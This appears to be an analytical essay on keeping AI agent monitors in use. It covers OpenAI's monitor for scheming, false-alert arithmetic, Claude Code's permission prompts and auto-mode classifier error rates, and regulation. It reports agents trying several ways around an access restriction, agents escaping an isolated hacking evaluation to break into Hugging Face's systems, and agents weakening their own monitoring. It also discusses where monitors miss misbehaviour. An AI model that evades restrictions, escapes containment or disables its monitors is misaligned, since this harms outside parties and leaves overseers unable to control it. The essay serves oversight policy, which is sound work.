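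In one flagged session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, so it rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. A flag like this at a university would have started a case against someone, but OpenAI used it to correct its instructions.

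OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported independently, and others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but the comparison is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they happen to notice. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects. The company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real sessions. The lack of top-level alerts could therefore mean either that no agent schemed or that the monitor failed to detect scheming.

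### Twenty thousand false alerts

OpenAI did not give an exact number of sessions. Suppose there were 20 million, nearly all of them harmless. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate Turnitin first claimed for its detector, would produce 20,000 false alerts in five months, or about 133 a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 33 hours a day, enough work for six people spending six hours a day on it.

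The real monitor raised far fewer moderate alerts. Even if all 1,000 had been false, the false positive rate would have been 0.005 per cent, or one in every 20,000 sessions. Reviewers would have had about seven alerts a day, less than two hours' work. This count excludes alerts below the moderate level, which also take time if someone reads them.

Even at that rate, precision could be very low. If 10 sessions out of the 20 million involved serious sabotage and the monitor caught eight, fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, the monitor could raise only eight false ones in five months. OpenAI's deliberate tests make precision look better than it would be in ordinary use, because staff created the misbehaviour in those sessions. But the tests also give reviewers some correct alerts to find among the false ones.

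### An alert that did not stop a test

The monitor covered more than 99.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but that figure did not include the company's research experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding, and less on research.

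Another tool, a cybersecurity monitor, had already warned staff of suspicious activity in the research network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped. A second alert on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had taken control of a shared software service. They took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents began escaping through a different flaw.

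OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company reached that conclusion in hindsight, and the June alert had also reached the right people. They underestimated its seriousness, perhaps because a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking.

The company has since changed its response to severe alerts. It now pages staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Students at Australian Catholic University waited months under a similar burden of proof, but a company that pauses an experiment mainly loses time and computing power. Still, if most severe alerts are false, researchers will resent the pauses, and responders may become too quick to call a flag false.

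### Habitual approval of agents' requests

An AI agent can also ask a person for permission before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did this by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

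A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to read.

Anthropic tested the habit directly with 1,053 paid testers in a specially built coding environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. The laboratory experiments on alarms did not settle when people give up checking, but in this test attention faded within a single session.

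The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects, since they had nothing of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote as the replacement for these requests.

Many real users also found ways to avoid the permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission requests switched off. This disuse happened without any institution deciding to abandon the check.

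### A classifier in place of the requests

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses an AI classifier to check risky actions before the agent carries them out. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully. In March 2026, the company published the rates at which the classifier wrongly blocks and wrongly allows actions.

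| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 per cent | 6.6 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Both stages | 0.4 per cent | 17 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false flags but more than doubled the misses. Few developers would tolerate the first stage alone for long, because if errors are independent, a session with 25 checked actions would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one false block. With both stages, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

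The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

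In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and it leaves out unflagged sessions.

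Anthropic's August article is less informative about false flags. It reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at the false positive rate from March, about 10 per cent of sessions with 25 checked actions each would include a block even if the agents never did anything dangerous. Gusto's figure is useful only if we also know the share of blocks that were correct.

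### Old causes in a new setting

The reasons institutions abandoned other oversight tools apply to agent monitors to different degrees, depending mostly on whether a company is monitoring its own agents or its customers.

| Cause | Monitors of a company's own agents | Monitors of customers' use |
|---|---|---|
| Rare targets | Applies | Applies |
| Overloaded reviewers | Applies, and grows with the number of agents | Applies |
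| Wrongly flagged people | Mostly absent | Applies |
| Lawsuits | Mostly reversed | Push in both directions |
| Public distrust | Often reversed after an incident | Applies in part |
| Contract renewal | Absent if the company built the monitor | Applies if the customer buys it separately |

Serious sabotage by agents seems to be as rare as fraud was among telephone benefit claims, so most severe alerts may be false. After months without a real case, a monitor can also look like a waste of money, just as New York's weapons scanners looked like a failure after finding no guns. But agents work around restrictions much more often than they scheme, if they scheme at all, so reviewers using an internal monitor can find milder problems worth fixing in the meantime.

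A shortage of reviewers is likely to be a bigger problem for monitoring agents than it was for checking benefit claims. A welfare agency receives roughly as many claims as there are people in need, but a company can increase its number of agents tenfold within a year. At the same false positive rate, reviewers would receive ten times as many false alerts. A second AI model could check the alerts first, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitoring tool.

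Universities turned against AI detectors in large part because the detectors wrongly flagged people. When a company's monitor wrongly flags an internal agent, the employee using the agent may lose some time and reviewers may read the employee's conversation, but nobody loses a degree or has to repay a benefit. OpenAI limits how many conversations people read by showing them only the sessions that look problematic.

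The lack of victims makes an internal monitor easier to keep, but it also removes a way of finding errors. Washington State's hearing boards learned about weak accusations because students contested them. An agent won't contest a flag, so a company will discover the monitor's false positives only if reviewers investigate carefully and record what they find.

A monitor can block customers' work, restrict their accounts or report them to the police. Customers' complaints have already led Anthropic to loosen its biology filter on Claude Fable 5. They cannot simply make a company drop the monitor, but they can switch to a competitor with fewer checks.

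Lawsuits over internal agents are more likely to come from outsiders whom an agent harmed than from anyone wrongly flagged. An alert that staff received and dismissed, like the one on 27 June, could become evidence against the company. The risk of such lawsuits mostly gives the company a reason to strengthen its monitoring. When the company monitors customers, it risks lawsuits both for doing too little about a flag, as after the Tumbler Ridge attack, and for acting on a false one.

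Public distrust ended tools in Chicago and Pittsburgh partly because residents objected to being watched. But few people object to a company watching its own software, and after an incident they are more likely to ask why nobody was watching it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute made real-time monitoring a condition of restarting the tests. Customers may still object to monitors that read their own conversations.

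A company that builds its own monitor has no contract renewal date. This protects the monitor from ending as ShotSpotter did in Chicago, but it also means that no fixed date requires anyone to check whether the monitor works. A business that uses another company's agent can often change the settings at any time. Anthropic, for instance, lets administrators turn off auto mode for their whole organisation.

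### Delay, cost and competition

Checking an action before it happens takes time. If each check takes one second, 2,000 checks add about 33 minutes to a long task. Claude Code's auto mode reduces the delay by not checking low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, and by running its slower second stage only when the first stage flags an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that it might have a small effect on cost and speed.

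OpenAI avoids the delay by reviewing sessions afterwards, but a capable model still has to read all of them. At a hypothetical five cents a session, reviewing 20 million sessions would cost $1 million. A cheaper model might review them for a tenth of that but miss more problems, and OpenAI would have trouble measuring how many more. In August, Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, which removed their financial reason to turn it off but gave Anthropic one to make it cheaper to run.

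Competition can sometimes favour monitoring. Auto mode replaced a more annoying check, and Anthropic says that its business users who adopted it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Those users may have been more productive anyway, but a company can sell a monitor that lets agents run unattended for hours. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has no such commercial appeal. If a false alert pauses a large experiment for half a day while a rival prepares a new model, managers may want to raise the threshold for future alerts.

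An AI agent, unlike an essay or a gunshot, can affect the tool that monitors it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during routine coding work.

A monitor can lose its value even if nobody changes it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current methods largely work well but depend on features of today's models that may not last. Monitors like OpenAI's, for example, rely on models that reason in readable text. If a company switched to a better-performing model that reasoned internally, the monitor would have much less to read and might raise fewer flags.

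The experts disagreed about how likely such models are to take over and whether monitoring actions alone would be enough. AISI's December 2026 update, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that several features that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

### Keeping a useful monitor running

Most oversight tools that lasted left staff with a manageable amount of work. Before setting a monitor's threshold, a company can work out how many flags its reviewers can handle. Suppose, as in the earlier staffing example, that five reviewers can together handle 120 flags a day. If the company runs 20 million sessions in five months, or about 133,000 a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.09 per cent of them. Nurses at the University of Michigan had no such limit on sepsis alerts when the alerts surged in 2020, and the hospital paused them.

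A threshold based only on staffing may let too many real cases through. Before switching the monitor on, the company should test it on known cases at that threshold. If it misses too many, the company needs more reviewers or a better monitor.

Graded responses limit the harm from false flags. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. At a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 250 checked actions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false block. If each block ended the session, users would probably turn the classifier off. Michigan's MiDAS system, by contrast, turned flags directly into findings of fraud.

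The method is less suitable for the most dangerous actions, so OpenAI's new rule calls for a pause. OpenAI has not yet published how often its severe alerts are false, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff will be able to tolerate the rule.

Publishing rates of both false alarms and misses would make it harder to weaken a monitor without anyone noticing. Anthropic's March figures show both what its second stage gained and what it lost, unlike the drop in its biology filter's fallbacks. Companies will mostly have to estimate misses from planted cases, because real cases are so rare. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

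Appeals matter most for customers. At YouTube in 2020, appeals corrected mistakes and showed that the software had become less accurate. Adelphi University's case is a reason to send appeals to someone who did not make the first decision. Inside an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a customer is a researcher who thinks an alert has wrongly paused an experiment. That researcher needs a quick way to object, but the person who decides the appeal should not be responsible for the project's deadline.

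A company could also write down in advance when it may switch a monitor off and when it may resume work after an alarm. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations two days after taking the compromised service offline, and agents found another way out the next day. AISI set three conditions for resuming its riskiest tests: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. In October, after completing the first phase of this work, it resumed most of its testing. Outsiders can compare what AISI promised with what it did, although this doesn't prove that its tests are now safe.

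Legal duties can keep a tool in use while its makers improve it, as they did with terrain warnings in aircraft. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and to report serious incidents. It also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, to monitor those systems. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover many of the agents that companies use internally.

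In the US, minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under a voluntary accord from September 2026 between the White House and AI companies. The standards could require companies to monitor their agents, but companies can withdraw from an accord more easily than they can avoid a law. The standards would also have to cover how quickly staff respond and who can stop the work, because OpenAI had a working alert on 27 June and that was not enough.

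Outside reviewers could check whether companies keep to such rules. In early 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the use and monitoring of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop. METR expected that making one hard to stop would become easier for agents within months.

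The companies could withdraw from the review without anyone announcing it, and could remove private information from the published version. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. A voluntary review like this might not reveal that a company had quietly cut back its monitoring.

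### When a company should drop a monitor

Institutions are right to abandon some monitors. A poor monitor uses up reviewers' time and computing power, and it can make managers feel safe when they are not. If OpenAI's monitor could not detect scheming, a record of five months without a top-level alert would be worse than no record, because people might rely on it.

Harm to wrongly flagged people was a strong reason to drop AI-writing detectors, but it is a much weaker reason to drop a monitor of internal agents. Whether to drop such a monitor depends mainly on how much it catches that nothing else would. We can calculate this for the old permission requests using Anthropic's experiment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers blocked only six of those it had allowed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but it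 would also have interrupted people dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Judging by those figures, Anthropic was right to stop asking for approval of every routine action. The result may not apply to an engineer who is about to change a live system and knows exactly what could break. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.
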